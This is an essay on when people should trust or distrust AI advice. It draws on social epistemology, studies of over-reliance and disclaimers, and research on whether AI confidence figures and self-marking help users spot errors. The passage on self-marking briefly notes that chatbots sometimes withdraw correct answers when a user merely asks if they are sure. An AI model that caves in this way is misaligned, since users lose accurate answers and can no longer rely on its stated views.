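The experiment also gives reason to doubt that people and AI make independent mistakes. Each adviser was paired with its own five transcripts, and participants scored below chance on the worst adviser's transcripts even before they saw its guesses. The contestants who fooled GPT-4 may have been good at fooling people too, though with so few transcripts this could be a coincidence.

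Disclosing the system's accuracy helped because the figure was true. The researchers had set it themselves. Most users would get such a figure from the company that sells the system or from someone who has tested it, and would have to trust that it holds for questions like theirs.

A user's estimate of her own accuracy may be no better. Suppose the person who is right 70% of the time believes she is right 95% of the time. She would expect to disagree with a system that is right 90% of the time on 14% of questions, but would in fact disagree on 34%. The difference ought to make her suspicious, but she can't tell from it which estimate is wrong. If she keeps believing she is right 95% of the time, she can explain all the disagreements by concluding that the system is right only 68% of the time. She needs correct answers from some other source to find out that she has overestimated her own accuracy.

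The best-known recent evidence suggests that people who know more about AI are worse at judging their own performance when they use it. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), Daniela Fernandes, Robin Welsch and colleagues had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law-school admission test. The participants did about 3 points better than a comparison population but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. Those with higher AI literacy judged their scores less accurately, and the pattern held in a second study with 452 people.

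These results are correlations, so they don't show that teaching people about AI would make them worse at judging themselves. People who are comfortable with AI may simply be more confident. The participants also estimated how well they did with the AI's help, whereas the calculation requires a user to know how well she does without it. The studies do show that a user can't assume she is well calibrated just because she understands how AI works. This is probably consistent with the view of Paaßen and colleagues, who describe AI literacy as the knowledge and skills for using AI well, and propose healthy distrust as a complement concerned with recognising questionable uses.

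### Does her own judgement deserve priority?

The calculation treats the user as one more source with an error rate. She might object that her judgement has special standing, since even a decision to follow the system is hers.

Richard Foley's view gives some support to a user who distrusts a system that knows more than she does. According to Goldman's *Experts* (2001), Foley holds that people may trust others without any evidence that they are reliable, but that when someone else's opinion conflicts with their own, they initially have more reason to trust themselves. Goldman asks why trust in others should take second place if it is as fundamental as Foley says. Even if Foley is right, evidence that the other party is better placed to judge can outweigh this initial priority. A user has such evidence if she knows that the system is right 90% of the time and that she is right 70% of the time.

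In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski argues, much as Foley does, that consistency gives people who trust themselves a reason to trust others with similar faculties. She adds that a careful person trusts herself most when she is honestly trying to find the truth, and so has reason to trust others who are doing the same.

This argument is hard to extend to AI. A program that reads X-rays does not share a doctor's faculties, and nobody has to suppose that it cares about the truth, so a user can't infer its reliability from its similarity to her. She may be tempted to do so when a chatbot writes like a thoughtful person, but its prose is poor evidence of how it arrived at its answer.

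Zagzebski's account of authority fits AI better. She thinks a person can accept someone as an authority if the person conscientiously judges that adopting the authority's belief is more likely to lead to the truth than working the question out alone. The authority's belief should then replace the person's own reasons about the question. The user who is right 70% of the time seems to be in this position, since she gets the best results by ignoring her own answers.

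Jennifer Lackey has objected that people who defer to an authority by setting aside all their own reasons can no longer recognise when it tells them something outrageous. The objection is even stronger for AI, because software can fail in ways that no competent person would. If a program finds pneumonia on an X-ray of a hand, a hospital porter can see that it is wrong. He would be foolish to ignore the error just because the program usually does better than he would. That accuracy is a reason to defer to it on ordinary chest X-rays, and he can see that this is an X-ray of a hand.

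Philosophers also disagree about whether an AI system can be an epistemic authority. Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine argued in 2024 that expertise requires understanding, which AI systems lack however accurate they are, though a person and a system working well together could have it. Other philosophers define experts by what they do for other people. One such definition, discussed in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, is someone able to help laypeople cognitively. Its proponents had people in mind, but the definition does not mention understanding, so an accurate program might come close to meeting it. The dispute matters little to a patient deciding whether to believe a diagnosis, because she needs evidence that the system is accurate in cases like hers whether or not it counts as an expert.

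### Choosing between experts

Goldman asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. A patient has this problem if her doctor rejects a program's diagnosis. She could try to settle the medical question herself or to find out which of the two is more reliable. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with Goldman that settling the question herself is unpromising, because she lacks the experts' training, but it offers less hope than he does that novices can reach a better justified judgement.

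Goldman lists five kinds of evidence about the experts: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, ratings and credentials, interests and biases, and past record. He had human experts in mind, and when one of the experts is a machine, some of these kinds are much better evidence than others.

A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's argument is sound, but Goldman suggests that she can still learn something from watching two experts debate. If one answers every objection and the other never manages to, that is a sign, though not proof, that the first has greater expertise. He adds that quick, smooth replies may suggest that an expert has thought about the objections before, but warns that skilled debaters and coached witnesses can give such replies too.

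A chatbot's quick, smooth replies are almost no evidence that it is right, because it answers fluently even when it is wrong, and companies train chatbots partly on which answers people prefer. But a novice can still check some parts of an answer. Goldman distinguishes esoteric statements, which only experts can assess, from exoteric ones, which anybody can. Most patients can't assess whether a drug interacts with grapefruit, but they can check whether the article the chatbot cites exists. If it doesn't, they have a reason to doubt the claim it was supposed to support. They learn much less from finding that the article exists, because the chatbot may have misdescribed it.

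Agreement among experts is useful only under a condition that Goldman states precisely. Suppose expert X believes a claim and expert Y then agrees. Y's agreement adds support only if

When X believes a claim, Y is more likely to believe it too if it is true than if it is false.

Suppose one person, Y, is just as likely to follow another person X's mistakes as X's correct opinions. Y's agreement then adds no evidence that X is right, even if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time. Goldman's extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes.

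The condition matters for anyone who checks one AI system's answer with another. If two programs are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, an answer they agree on is almost 99% likely to be right. But if the second program is closely related to the first, and repeats 99% of its correct answers and 80% of its mistakes, their agreement raises the probability only from 90% to about 92%.

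In *When experts disagree*, David Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that dependent opinions can sometimes add support. He argues that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's examples are unconvincing. For instance, people may choose carefully whom to follow, in which case the size of an expert's following is evidence about the expert. This is less plausible for two programs from the same company, since neither chose to follow the other.

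Ratings and credentials are harder to interpret for AI than for people. A medical degree shows that a doctor has passed examinations and spent years treating people under supervision. A person who passes those examinations can usually do many related things that nobody tested. An AI system may pass the same examinations but fail at something a first-year student would find easy, so its score supports fewer conclusions. Credentials can mislead even for people. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's argument that mental health professionals have much less expertise than their many credentials suggest.

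Goldman thinks that an expert's past record may be a novice's best evidence. A novice can sometimes check that record without having known the right answers beforehand, because a question can be esoteric (only experts can answer it) at one time and exoteric (novices can answer it too) later. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city that day will know. Similarly, a novice can't predict which repair will fix an air conditioner, but she can tell afterwards whether it is running.

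Novices can test an AI more easily than they can test a human expert. Goldman points out that a juror can't investigate an expert witness's record. A chatbot user can ask as many questions as she likes, including some whose answers she already knows. A few questions can expose a very bad system but do little to distinguish a good one from a mediocre one. A system that is right 45% of the time has only about a 2% chance of answering five questions in a row correctly, compared with about 33% for one that is right 80% of the time and 59% for one that is right 90% of the time.

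The questions she can check may also be easier for the system than the ones she needs help with. And the company may update the system after she has tested it. Goldman says novices can count an expert's good record in favor of the people that expert has trained. An old version's record is weaker evidence for a new version of a program, because retraining may improve some abilities and damage others.

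### Grounds that need little technical knowledge

The remaining item on Goldman's list is interests and biases, which he says are often among the easiest things for a novice to find out. He cites a 1999 study in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues compared published economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Analyses funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with only 5% for those funded by drug companies. A reader can use this without knowing any pharmacology. If 95% of company-funded analyses reach no unfavourable conclusion, she learns little about a drug from one more like them.

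The figures don't prove that the companies distorted the research. A company may pay for an analysis only when it expects a good result, or it may leave bad results unpublished. Either way, the reader sees an unrepresentative selection of results.

The people who build an AI system, sell it and use it on others have income to protect, even though the system itself does not. Their financial interest gives a customer grounds to suspect her insurer's scoring system, and helps her work out which mistakes to look for. If the insurer profits from high scores, she has a reason to question a high score, while a surprisingly low one is more credible because the insurer had no motive to produce it. The same holds for an automated system that decides customer refunds.

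Incentives are much weaker evidence of how often mistakes happen. Nearly every company that sells AI profits from it, and many of their products work well. A customer therefore has good reason to give less weight to a company's own figures and to ask for evidence from someone who doesn't share its incentive, but she can't calculate from that incentive that the system is right 45% of the time.

Someone who knows less than the system can also ask whether it was in a position to know. Goldman imagines a woman sitting in a parked car with her eyes closed while a man nearby describes the passing traffic. She has some reason to believe him until she opens her eyes and sees that he is wearing a blindfold. Similarly, if a person asks a chatbot to summarise a contract and then discovers that the file never uploaded, she has an excellent reason to distrust the summary, even if the chatbot knows far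 more contract law than she does.

Even an alert person can't discover some grounds for distrust on her own. Paaßen and colleagues observe that discrimination by AI has central causes while people feel its effects individually, and that few organisations have the resources to combine these experiences into a larger picture. An applicant who is refused a loan sees only that decision, but she would need to know whether the lender's system refuses people like her more often than others.

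Good grounds for distrust may also be of little practical use, because a person may have to use the system or follow its output anyway. Paaßen and colleagues mention employers who require staff to follow software and welfare offices that require applicants to use it.

### When is a hunch good evidence?

An experienced user sometimes feels that an answer is wrong without being able to say why. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein describe when such a feeling deserves trust. Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of intuition, while Klein had studied how firefighters and other professionals use it successfully. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

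Herbert Simon viewed skilled intuition as recognition. An expert recognizes patterns she has learned, often without noticing what in the situation reminded her of them. For this to work, the situation must contain cues that reliably go with certain outcomes, and she must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. The feedback should be quick and clear.

Nurses caring for newborn babies meet both conditions. Beth Crandall and her colleagues studied nurses who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they did it, but detailed interviews revealed the cues they used. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings. By contrast, experts who make long-term political forecasts get little help from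 experience, because the events are too hard to predict and feedback arrives years later.

Feedback can even mislead people. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands in between, he gave them the disease, which made his hunches appear correct. A loan officer who refuses applicants that a program wanted to accept gets no feedback, because she never finds out whether they would have repaid.

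Feeling certain does not make up for a lack of these conditions. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people cannot tell whether an intuition is correct from how it feels. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. The training school's results showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he remained just as confident in each new one.

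A doctor who uses a diagnostic program needs to recognise both what is wrong with the patient and when the program is likely to be wrong. She may have practised the first skill for twenty years, but she can learn the second only by seeing many of the program's reports and finding out afterwards which were mistaken. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal among professionals. The danger is that a doctor who is rightly confident in her judgement of patients will be equally confident in her judgement of the program.

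A doctor's knowledge of human mistakes may not help her much in predicting an AI system's mistakes. Peters cites adversarial examples, inputs altered to make an AI system fail, as evidence that its failures can be very different from a person's. The doctor might therefore double-check a program on faint shadows, which people often miss, but accept its wrong report on an X-ray that any colleague would read correctly. Peters says that appropriate trust includes an intuition about when to expect errors. By Kahneman and Klein's standards, the doctor could develop that intuition only if the errors follow a pattern she can notice and the program doesn't change faster than she can learn.

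Even skilled intuition may be less accurate than a formula. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared human judgements with mechanical ones. The mechanical method did better in 63 studies, the two did about equally well in 65, and people did better in 8. Most of these studies involved weak and uncertain cues, where a formula has an advantage because it is consistent. These results give a doctor a reason not to overrule a good program on a hunch about an ordinary case.

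A doctor has more reason to trust her feeling that a case is unusual than her confidence in a particular diagnosis. Kahneman and Klein think that experts are often good at recognising when a situation fits no familiar pattern, but poor at judging which of their own intuitions are correct. If something about a patient seems odd to her, the program's training may also have included few similar patients, so its usual accuracy may not apply. Her unease is a good reason to order another test, even though it doesn't identify the right diagnosis.

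## Does encouraging distrust improve people's use of AI?

Chatbot companies commonly put a line near the text box warning users that answers may be wrong and need checking. If such a warning made people better at catching errors, it would be the easiest way to spread healthy distrust. Psychologists at Paderborn tested a stronger version, telling people to stay sceptical and decide for themselves when to rely on AI advice, and found that it did not improve their decisions.

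### Why psychologists expected distrust to help

People who trust a message tend to take it as true and think of ideas that fit it. *The value of distrust* proposes that distrust interrupts this habit by bringing conflicting ideas to mind, even if the cause of the distrust has nothing to do with the message.

Schul, Mayo and Burnstein had tested this in three experiments, published as *Encoding under Trust and Distrust* (2004). People normally recognise a word faster after seeing one with a similar meaning, so "temporary" helps them recognise "transitory". But when the researchers made participants distrustful, they recognised "transitory" faster if it followed "permanent". Participants had no chance to prepare a strategy, so the researchers concluded that distrustful people automatically consider what would follow if a message were false. Mayer and Mussweiler reported in 2011 that distrust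 can also make people more creative. Peters and colleagues also list better memory and weaker confirmation bias as benefits.

None of these benefits is the same as being right more often. The distrust in the word experiments was unrelated to the words, so it would fail Paaßen and colleagues' relevance test for healthy distrust. It made people think of alternatives without indicating which was correct. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" and thinks of a blood clot has had a useful thought, but she still has to examine the patient to find out whether it is correct.

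*Trust or distrust?* (Mayo, 2024) reviews evidence that distrust counteracts people's tendency to accept information as true but can also make them believe disinformation. Someone who distrusts doctors may reject a false claim about a drug and then accept a worse one from a website that attacks doctors. Mayo therefore prefers that people pause to evaluate a claim, but Paaßen and colleagues note that this helps only those who already know something about the subject.

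### Four experiments with mock advice

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested whether encouraging distrust helps people who receive AI advice. Each of the 131 participants did one of two tasks. Some sorted drawings of red and blue shapes into two types, using rules they had to work out from examples. The others judged whether pictures of faces, objects, animals and landscapes were photographs or AI-generated images. The researchers ran each task once with students in a laboratory and once online, for a total of four experiments.

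Participants first classified 216 images without help. In a later session they classified the same images again, each with a label that supposedly came from an AI system but was actually produced by the researchers. Each label had a 90% chance of being right for the first 72 images. The chance then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks of 24 images, and returned to 90% for the last 72.

The researchers first told all participants that the system had done very well in a test but might make some errors. They told one group simply to use its labels, and the other to use them but remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on them. They also told the second group that some of the system's errors can be very obvious to humans, and that intuition is a useful guide to the others. To make sure participants took in the instructions, the researchers delivered them both aloud and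 in writing in the laboratory, and asked online participants to summarise them. The three best performers won a bonus (€40 in the laboratory).

Peters and Scharlau measured performance with d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which describes how well someone tells two categories apart. For the pictures, it is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of fake pictures that a person calls fake, and F is the share of real pictures that she calls fake. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Someone who calls 80% of the fakes and 20% of the real photographs fake has a d′ of about 1.7. So does someone who calls 95% of the fakes and 48% of the real photographs fake. The second person is much more suspicious than the first but no better at telling the pictures apart. A person who guesses has a d′ of zero.

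Working alone, participants had an average d′ of 0.95 and classified about 66% of the images correctly. With advice, their d′ rose to 1.83 and they classified about 79% correctly. The percentages here, and some in the table, are calculated from the published counts of answers. No group repeated the task without advice, so some of this gain may have come from seeing the images a second time. That doesn't affect the comparison between the two instructions.

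| | Sceptical instruction | Neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in d′ with advice | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Change in d′ when the advice was right | +1.4 | +1.5 |
| Change in d′ when the advice was wrong | −0.64 | −0.68 |
| Right advice that participants followed | 85% | 86% |
| Wrong advice that participants followed | 44% | 46% |
| Correct answers with advice | 79.2% | 79.4% |

Wrong advice harmed both groups about equally, and the small difference between them could easily be due to chance. Right advice helped the sceptical group slightly less, and this difference is less likely to be due to chance. Only one of the four experiments, the laboratory version of the shapes task, favoured the sceptical instruction. The online version gave the opposite result, and the two picture experiments showed little difference. Peters and Scharlau had expected a benefit and could not explain why the results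 varied.

A more direct test of healthy distrust is how well participants told bad advice from good. The sensitivity measure d′, calculated from the same counts, compares the share of wrong advice they rejected with the share of right advice they rejected. It is about 1.2 with either instruction. This calculation pools everyone's answers, so it is cruder than Peters and Scharlau's own analysis, but both lead to the conclusion that encouraging distrust did not make participants better at picking out errors.

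### When would more distrust have paid?

The labels were right about 80% of the time, so a participant who copied every label would have scored about 80%. On average, participants who thought about each image did no better, but this average combines two different situations.

When the advice was 90% accurate, participants in both groups had a d′ of about 2.0. For someone who leans towards neither answer, this corresponds to roughly 84% correct, so they would have done better to doubt the advice less. In the three worse blocks, where the advice was right only 60% of the time on average, d′ fell to between 1.3 and 1.4, or roughly 75% correct. Participants did much better than the advice in these blocks, and doubting it even more might have helped.

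A single instruction at the start could not suit both the good and the bad blocks. To benefit from it, participants would have had to apply it only in the bad blocks, and nobody told them which blocks those were.

Participants did notice that something had changed. They rated how much they trusted and distrusted the advice after every second block and at the end. Their trust fell and their distrust rose after the advice got worse, according to the paper's results section, Peters's dissertation and Paderborn University's press release, *AI study shows*. The paper's abstract reports the opposite, but this appears to be a slip. The drop to 75% accuracy made no clear difference to the ratings. They changed only after the blocks at 60% and 45%, and they did not recover when the advice improved again.

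Once the advice was good again, participants' performance returned to its earlier level, and so did their own estimate of how much they used the labels. They said they trusted the system less, but they still relied on it about as much as before. This is surprising given research on "algorithm aversion", the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Peters and Scharlau suggest that the occasional errors at the start may have reduced the effect of the later ones.

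The ratings also make it hard to treat these experiments as a test of distrust, because participants given the sceptical instruction did not clearly report more distrust than the others. If anything, distrust rose more in the neutral group when the advice got worse. The experiments therefore show that the instruction failed, but they don't show that distrust is unhelpful.

Differences between individuals give some evidence of what distrust itself does. People who reported more distrust lost less from wrong advice (a correlation of 0.32) but also gained less from right advice (−0.26). People who reported more trust showed the opposite pattern. We would expect this if distrustful people relied less on all advice, right or wrong. They may also have done slightly better overall, but the evidence for that is too weak to count on. The correlations also can't show that distrust caused these differences,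 since people who were good at the task may have distrusted the labels because they could see the mistakes.

### Looking for distrust in people's attention

People might sense an error without being able to report it, so Peters and colleagues looked for signs of healthy distrust in visual attention. They reasoned that a wrong label might make people look harder.

In their main experiment, 51 students saw two of the red and blue shapes at a time, with a label classifying both as the same type. The label could be right for both shapes, one of them or neither. Each shape flickered briefly, and the students said which had flickered first, then judged whether the label was correct for each shape. People judge the order of two flickers more easily if they process them quickly, and they tend to notice a flicker sooner if they are attending to that shape. From thousands of these order judgements,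 the researchers estimated how much visual information the students processed per second and how they divided their attention between the shapes.

Students processed about 112 flickers per second when both labels were right and 106 when both were wrong. The evidence for this difference is weak, although the abstract presents it as a reduction in attention. The plausible range ran from a gain of 2 to a loss of 14, and the researchers call the support "anecdotal". The reduction was also unrelated to how well students judged the labels. When one label was right and the other wrong, students divided their attention evenly between the two shapes, so the mistake did not attract extra attention.

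These students should have been good at noticing errors, because only people who had learned to classify at least 80% of the shapes correctly could take part. But they knew the AI labels were imaginary, and they had only three seconds for each judgement. People might pay more attention to errors if they believed the system was real or had longer to look.

The experiment also gave students a chance to pause. In a quarter of the trials, they could ask to see a shape again later before deciding, which is close to what Mayo recommends. Most students never used the option. Only 12 did, about ten times each on average, so the researchers could not tell whether it helped. Peters thinks the experiment was already demanding and the extra choice may have been too much.

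### Do warnings on chatbots work?

Peters and Scharlau compare their instruction to the disclaimers on chatbots, and cite mixed evidence on the effects of such disclaimers. Metzger and colleagues (2024) found that showing people a notice about a chatbot's limitations before a conversation did not change their attitudes to what the chatbot told them. Bo and colleagues (2024) found that disclaimers reduced over-reliance among learners using a language model.

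The two results may be compatible. Bo and colleagues' disclaimer appeared throughout the conversation, while Metzger and colleagues' notice appeared only beforehand, when users had no particular answer to apply it to. Peters and Scharlau think this may be the important difference. The studies also measured different things. People in the Paderborn experiments lowered their trust without lasting changes in how they used the advice, so a disclaimer could plausibly change how people use an answer without changing their opinion of the chatbot.

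The way an answer is written can also weaken the effect of a disclaimer. Anderl and colleagues found in 2024 that people searching for information with ChatGPT judged the information more credible when it was presented as a conversation. Someone who reads one disclaimer and then twenty fluent, helpful answers may reasonably give more weight to the answers, especially if the first few turn out to be right.

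Companies have another reason to print disclaimers, whether or not they work, because disclaimers can shift responsibility to users. Peters remarks that one would expect disclaimers to encourage critical use and not merely shift responsibility. If a disclaimer doesn't change behaviour, that shift may be its main effect. A user who copies a false answer can then be blamed for ignoring a warning that didn't help her recognise the mistake.

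The title of Paderborn University's press release includes the claim "Warnings often miss their target", which is broader than the evidence supports. In their experiments, Peters and Scharlau compared a mild warning with a stronger one, so both groups had heard that the system might make errors. They did not test a group that received no warning. Their results suggest that encouraging scepticism does little for people who already know that a system is fallible. A first warning might do more for someone who believes that chatbots look everything up in a reliable database.

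### How often do people follow wrong answers?

Participants in the Paderborn experiments followed 45% of the wrong advice, but in nearly half of those cases they had given the same wrong answer when working alone. A better measure of how often the advice misled them is how often they gave up a correct answer. When participants had classified an image correctly in the first session and then received wrong advice, they switched to the wrong answer about 35% of the time. When they had been wrong and the advice was right, they switched 74% of the time. Some people would have changed their answers on a second look anyway, so these figures partly reflect guessing.

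Newer studies have found over-reliance in more realistic settings. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers and a chatbot they had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. Compared with the accuracy of people who had no chatbot, participants' accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. The pattern persisted when the researchers paid participants for each correct answer and gave immediate feedback.

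AI errors can mislead even trained experts. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 physicians in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases, with a language model's recommendations available to consult. Half of the physicians received recommendations without errors and scored about 85% on average. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the cases, and the average score was about 73%. All of the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The errors lowered scores despite this training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

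Having people make their own decision before they see an AI's recommendation may reduce over-reliance more than a warning does. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and other ways to make people think before accepting a recommendation, such as making them wait for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing only the recommendation and an explanation, but did not eliminate it. People liked the most effective designs least. The benefits were greatest for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

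Unlike a warning, making people decide before they see the system's recommendation gives them their own answer to compare with it. They may never form one if they see the recommendation first. If the two answers differ, people can notice a possible error, though they can't tell from the difference alone which answer is right.

### What a general warning leaves out

One interpretation of these results is that a general warning doesn't help people tell right outputs from wrong ones, because it applies equally to every output. Peters and Scharlau did not test this. A participant who reads that the system makes mistakes and then sees a face labeled "real" knows no more about that face than she would have without the warning.

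People can do worse if they become more suspicious without knowing which advice to suspect. Of the labels that participants followed, 88% were right. If they had rejected ten more of these at random, they would on average have lost about nine correct answers and gained one. Extra distrust could improve their results only if they aimed it at the labels most likely to be wrong, which required knowledge that the instruction didn't give them. Paaßen and colleagues similarly think that healthy distrust typically mixes trust with distrust, and they connect this mixture with an accurate understanding of what a system can and can't do.

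The sceptical instruction did name one possible ground, intuition. But people develop reliable intuitions through practice with feedback, and these participants had little of either. In the shapes task, they received feedback only during practice. The picture task offered no such training, and intuition could even be harmful there. Peters and Scharlau cite a 2023 study in which people systematically mistook AI-generated faces for real ones. A person with this tendency who followed her intuition would reject the correct label "fake" beside a convincing face.

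Peters can't rule out other explanations. Participants may have read the instruction but given it little weight, or their experience of the advice over 216 images may have outweighed it. He recommends repeating the warning during the task, either at random or just before errors. If repetition alone made people better at rejecting wrong advice, that would weaken the interpretation given here. If only the warnings just before errors helped, that would strengthen it, because people could tell from the timing which outputs to doubt.

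The mock advice also limits what the experiments can show about real systems. The researchers chose at random which labels would be wrong, so the errors were unrelated to the kind of image. Participants could learn that the advice had become worse, but there was no pattern for them to find, such as failures on blue shapes or pictures of animals. Real systems often have such weaknesses, and a sceptical user may find them by looking. Peters and colleagues propose giving a mock system systematic errors of this kind and testing whether people's attention shifts once they have learned the pattern.

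The stakes were also low. Missing out on a bonus is much less serious than missing a blood clot, and Peters warns against treating the payment as a substitute for real danger. People who stood to lose more might take a warning more seriously and work harder on each image, but that would help only if the image contained something they could recognise.

Many everyday users, unlike the participants, can also look things up. A lawyer who gets a list of cases from a chatbot can search for each one in a legal database. A warning that prompts her to do so is useful even if it doesn't identify the invented case, because she can find it through the search. General warnings should therefore work best where people have an easy, independent way to check, and worst where they have only the output and their own impression of it. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same warning but only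 one group a means of checking.

A specific warning doesn't have the same weakness. Suppose a hospital tells its doctors that the pneumonia program often fails on X-rays from portable scanners. The doctors then know which reports to doubt and can keep relying on the rest. But somebody had to discover the fault by comparing the program's reports with confirmed diagnoses, and doctors who act on the warning are trusting that person's work.

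## Can AI systems supply the grounds for distrusting AI?

Most people who use AI have no one to compare its outputs with confirmed answers and find its weak points. But they can ask an AI system how confident it is in an answer, ask it to explain the answer, or have a second system check it. If the responses were good grounds for distrust, people could distrust AI in the right places without knowing much about the subject.

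### Using a source to certify itself

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to try to find out whether a man is honest by asking him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* uses his remark to introduce arguments that defend a source with premises from that source.

William Alston named this kind of argument "epistemically circular." *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston 1986) describes someone who tries to show that the senses are reliable by collecting many beliefs based on them and counting how many are true. Suppose 97% are. To check any of these beliefs, such as the belief that there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, somebody had to use their senses, by looking out of the window or at a photograph. The premises don't include the claim that the senses are reliable, but the person making the argument has to rely on that claim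 to accept them.

Alston thought such an argument could still justify its conclusion. If people can be justified in believing what they see without first showing that sight is reliable, they can use those beliefs as evidence about sight. But the argument can't persuade anyone who really doubts the source, because she will doubt every premise too. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* argues that accepting such arguments has more serious drawbacks than even Alston thought. On either view, a chatbot's assurances don't help a user who already doubts the chatbot.

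Jonathan Vogel described the best-known case in 2000. Roxanne has a car with an accurate fuel gauge, but she has no evidence that it is accurate. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and then that the gauge was right this time. She repeats this with other readings for weeks and concludes from the gauge's perfect record that it is reliable. Vogel called this bootstrapping and used the case to argue against reliabilism, which seems to allow each of her steps because the gauge is in fact reliable.

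Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects every theory on which a source can give someone knowledge before she knows that it is reliable. Requiring her to establish its reliability first would avoid the problem but bring back the trust regress, because she would need a second source to do that and would have to establish that source's reliability too.

In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum suggests that Roxanne's procedure fails because she knew before she started that no reading could count against the gauge, and an investigation that can't undermine a conclusion can't support it either. He compares her to a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if he has any, and otherwise to invent convincing ones. The king will hear the same kind of stories either way, so he can't learn the answer from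 them, even if they are all true.

Alston's tolerance of circular arguments is easier to accept for the senses than for AI. He calls a source basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to draw on it, and the senses are probably basic. Roxanne's gauge is not, because she could check the fuel level with a dipstick. A chatbot is not basic either, because people can check its answers without using it.

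### A chatbot that marks its own answers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot 100 questions and then asks it to mark its own answers. It approves all its correct answers and some of its wrong ones. If *a* is the share of its answers that are correct and *s* is the share of its wrong answers that it approves, its score will be

score = a + (1 − a) × s

| Correct answers | Share of wrong answers it approves | Score it gives itself |
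|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 100% | 100 |
| 95 of 100 | 100% | 100 |
| 60 of 100 | 90% | 96 |
| 95 of 100 | 20% | 96 |

The user sees only the last column. A score of 96 or even 100 could come from a chatbot that is right 60% of the time or from one that is right 95% of the time. To tell the two chatbots apart, she would need to know how often the chatbot approves its own mistakes, which she can learn only by checking some of its answers another way.

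Self-marking is more useful for finding faults. If the chatbot rejects an answer it gave a minute earlier, at least one of its two outputs is wrong, and the user can know this without trusting either. If the gauge in Roxanne's parked car swung from full to empty within a minute, she would also have a reason to doubt it. So a source that can't certify itself can give people reasons to distrust it. But the contradiction doesn't show which output is wrong, and chatbots sometimes withdraw a correct answer just because a user asks if they are sure.

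### Stated confidence

A chatbot can also attach a confidence figure to each answer, such as "80% sure". These figures are calibrated if answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time. But calibration alone doesn't show a user which answers to doubt. A chatbot that is right 75% of the time and attaches "75%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, yet its figure is no more useful than a general warning.

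To pick out doubtful answers, a user needs confidence scores that are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, or AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward (2026)* reports that one well-known method averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. This is useful but far from perfect. In an example from the same paper, a model with well-calibrated confidence has to withhold more than half of its correct answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%.

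The figures that models state vary a great deal in quality. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They scored each model's confidence with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

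where p is the stated probability that an answer is right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is 90% confident loses only 0.01 if it is right but 0.81 if it is wrong. A model that guessed at random among four options and always gave its confidence as 25% would score about 0.19. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and the worst scored 0.367.

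ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. But the two models they compare have the same Brier score to three decimal places, so this is weak evidence. The Brier score also rewards accuracy as well as calibration. The five models that did worse than the random guesser show more clearly that a stated figure can be worthless even when a model answers many questions correctly.

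An AI system's confidence estimates can be badly wrong as probabilities and still be useful for ranking problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. They removed 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the question was unclear. The model gave itself an average 61.7% chance of solving each of the other 87, which amounts to about 54 solutions, but it solved nine. Putting 50% on every problem would have given a better Brier score, a measure of how accurate probability estimates are.

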